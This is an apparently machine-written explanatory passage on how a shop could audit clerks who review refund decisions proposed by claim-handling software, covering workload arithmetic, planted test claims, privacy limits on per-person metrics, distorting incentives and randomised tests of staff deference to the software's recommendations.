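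The best first repair is probably to connect the software to the courier's live records. This would prevent many of those payments and might give clerks the information they lacked for some of the eight errors that even the colleague missed. The shop should also cancel the postal-strike instruction, though this would send the clerks another 30 claims a day, adding two hours of checking.

Restoring the 30-minute window would help, but the clerks still could not check every proposal properly. Checking the 7,200 proposals they could veto in March would take 480 hours, and two clerks work only 320. A third clerk would bring the hours available to 480, leaving no time for the extra late-parcel claims. The manager could instead raise the €20 limit so that clerks have fewer claims to check. The software would then settle more claims alone, but this time the manager would have decided which ones.

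### Costs and blind spots

The audit wouldn't take much of the clerks' time. They would need under three hours to check 40 planted claims properly, and the auditor would need about seven hours to compare 200 payments with the courier's records at two minutes each. Writing believable claims and making sure the payment system ignores them would probably take longer, and a mistake there could send money to an invented customer. In a hospital, a planted prescription could reach a real patient, so a simulator may be the only safe place for the test.

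In *Adoption Telemetry*, a paper on tracking how workers take up AI, Young (2026) warns that scoring each person would turn the measurements into surveillance and damage the trust that honest data depends on. Young recommends reporting only on groups above a minimum size. But a team average can hide one clerk who approves everything unread. The shop could let clerks see their own results and give managers only the team's, though managers would then depend on that clerk to admit the problem.

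Incentives can also distort the results. If the shop pays clerks for overrides, they will reject more sound claims, and if it punishes slow work, they will approve more claims without reading them. It may be safest to use these measures to decide how many staff to hire and which settings to change, without letting them affect anyone's pay.

Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistakes the tester has thought of. Similarly, logs contain only cases that reached the system. If confusing software leads a customer to give up before making a claim, no clerk gets to decide it and the logs don't include it.

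A seeded test also can't work when there is no wrong answer to plant, as in the study where analysts usually chose whichever method their AI agent favoured. An organisation could use that study's design and randomly vary which of two acceptable options the software recommends. If staff choose an option 80% of the time when the software recommends it and 30% of the time when it recommends the other, the recommendation changes the choice in about half of cases. Some customers would get an option that the software wouldn't normally recommend, so the organisation would need to be confident that both are acceptable.
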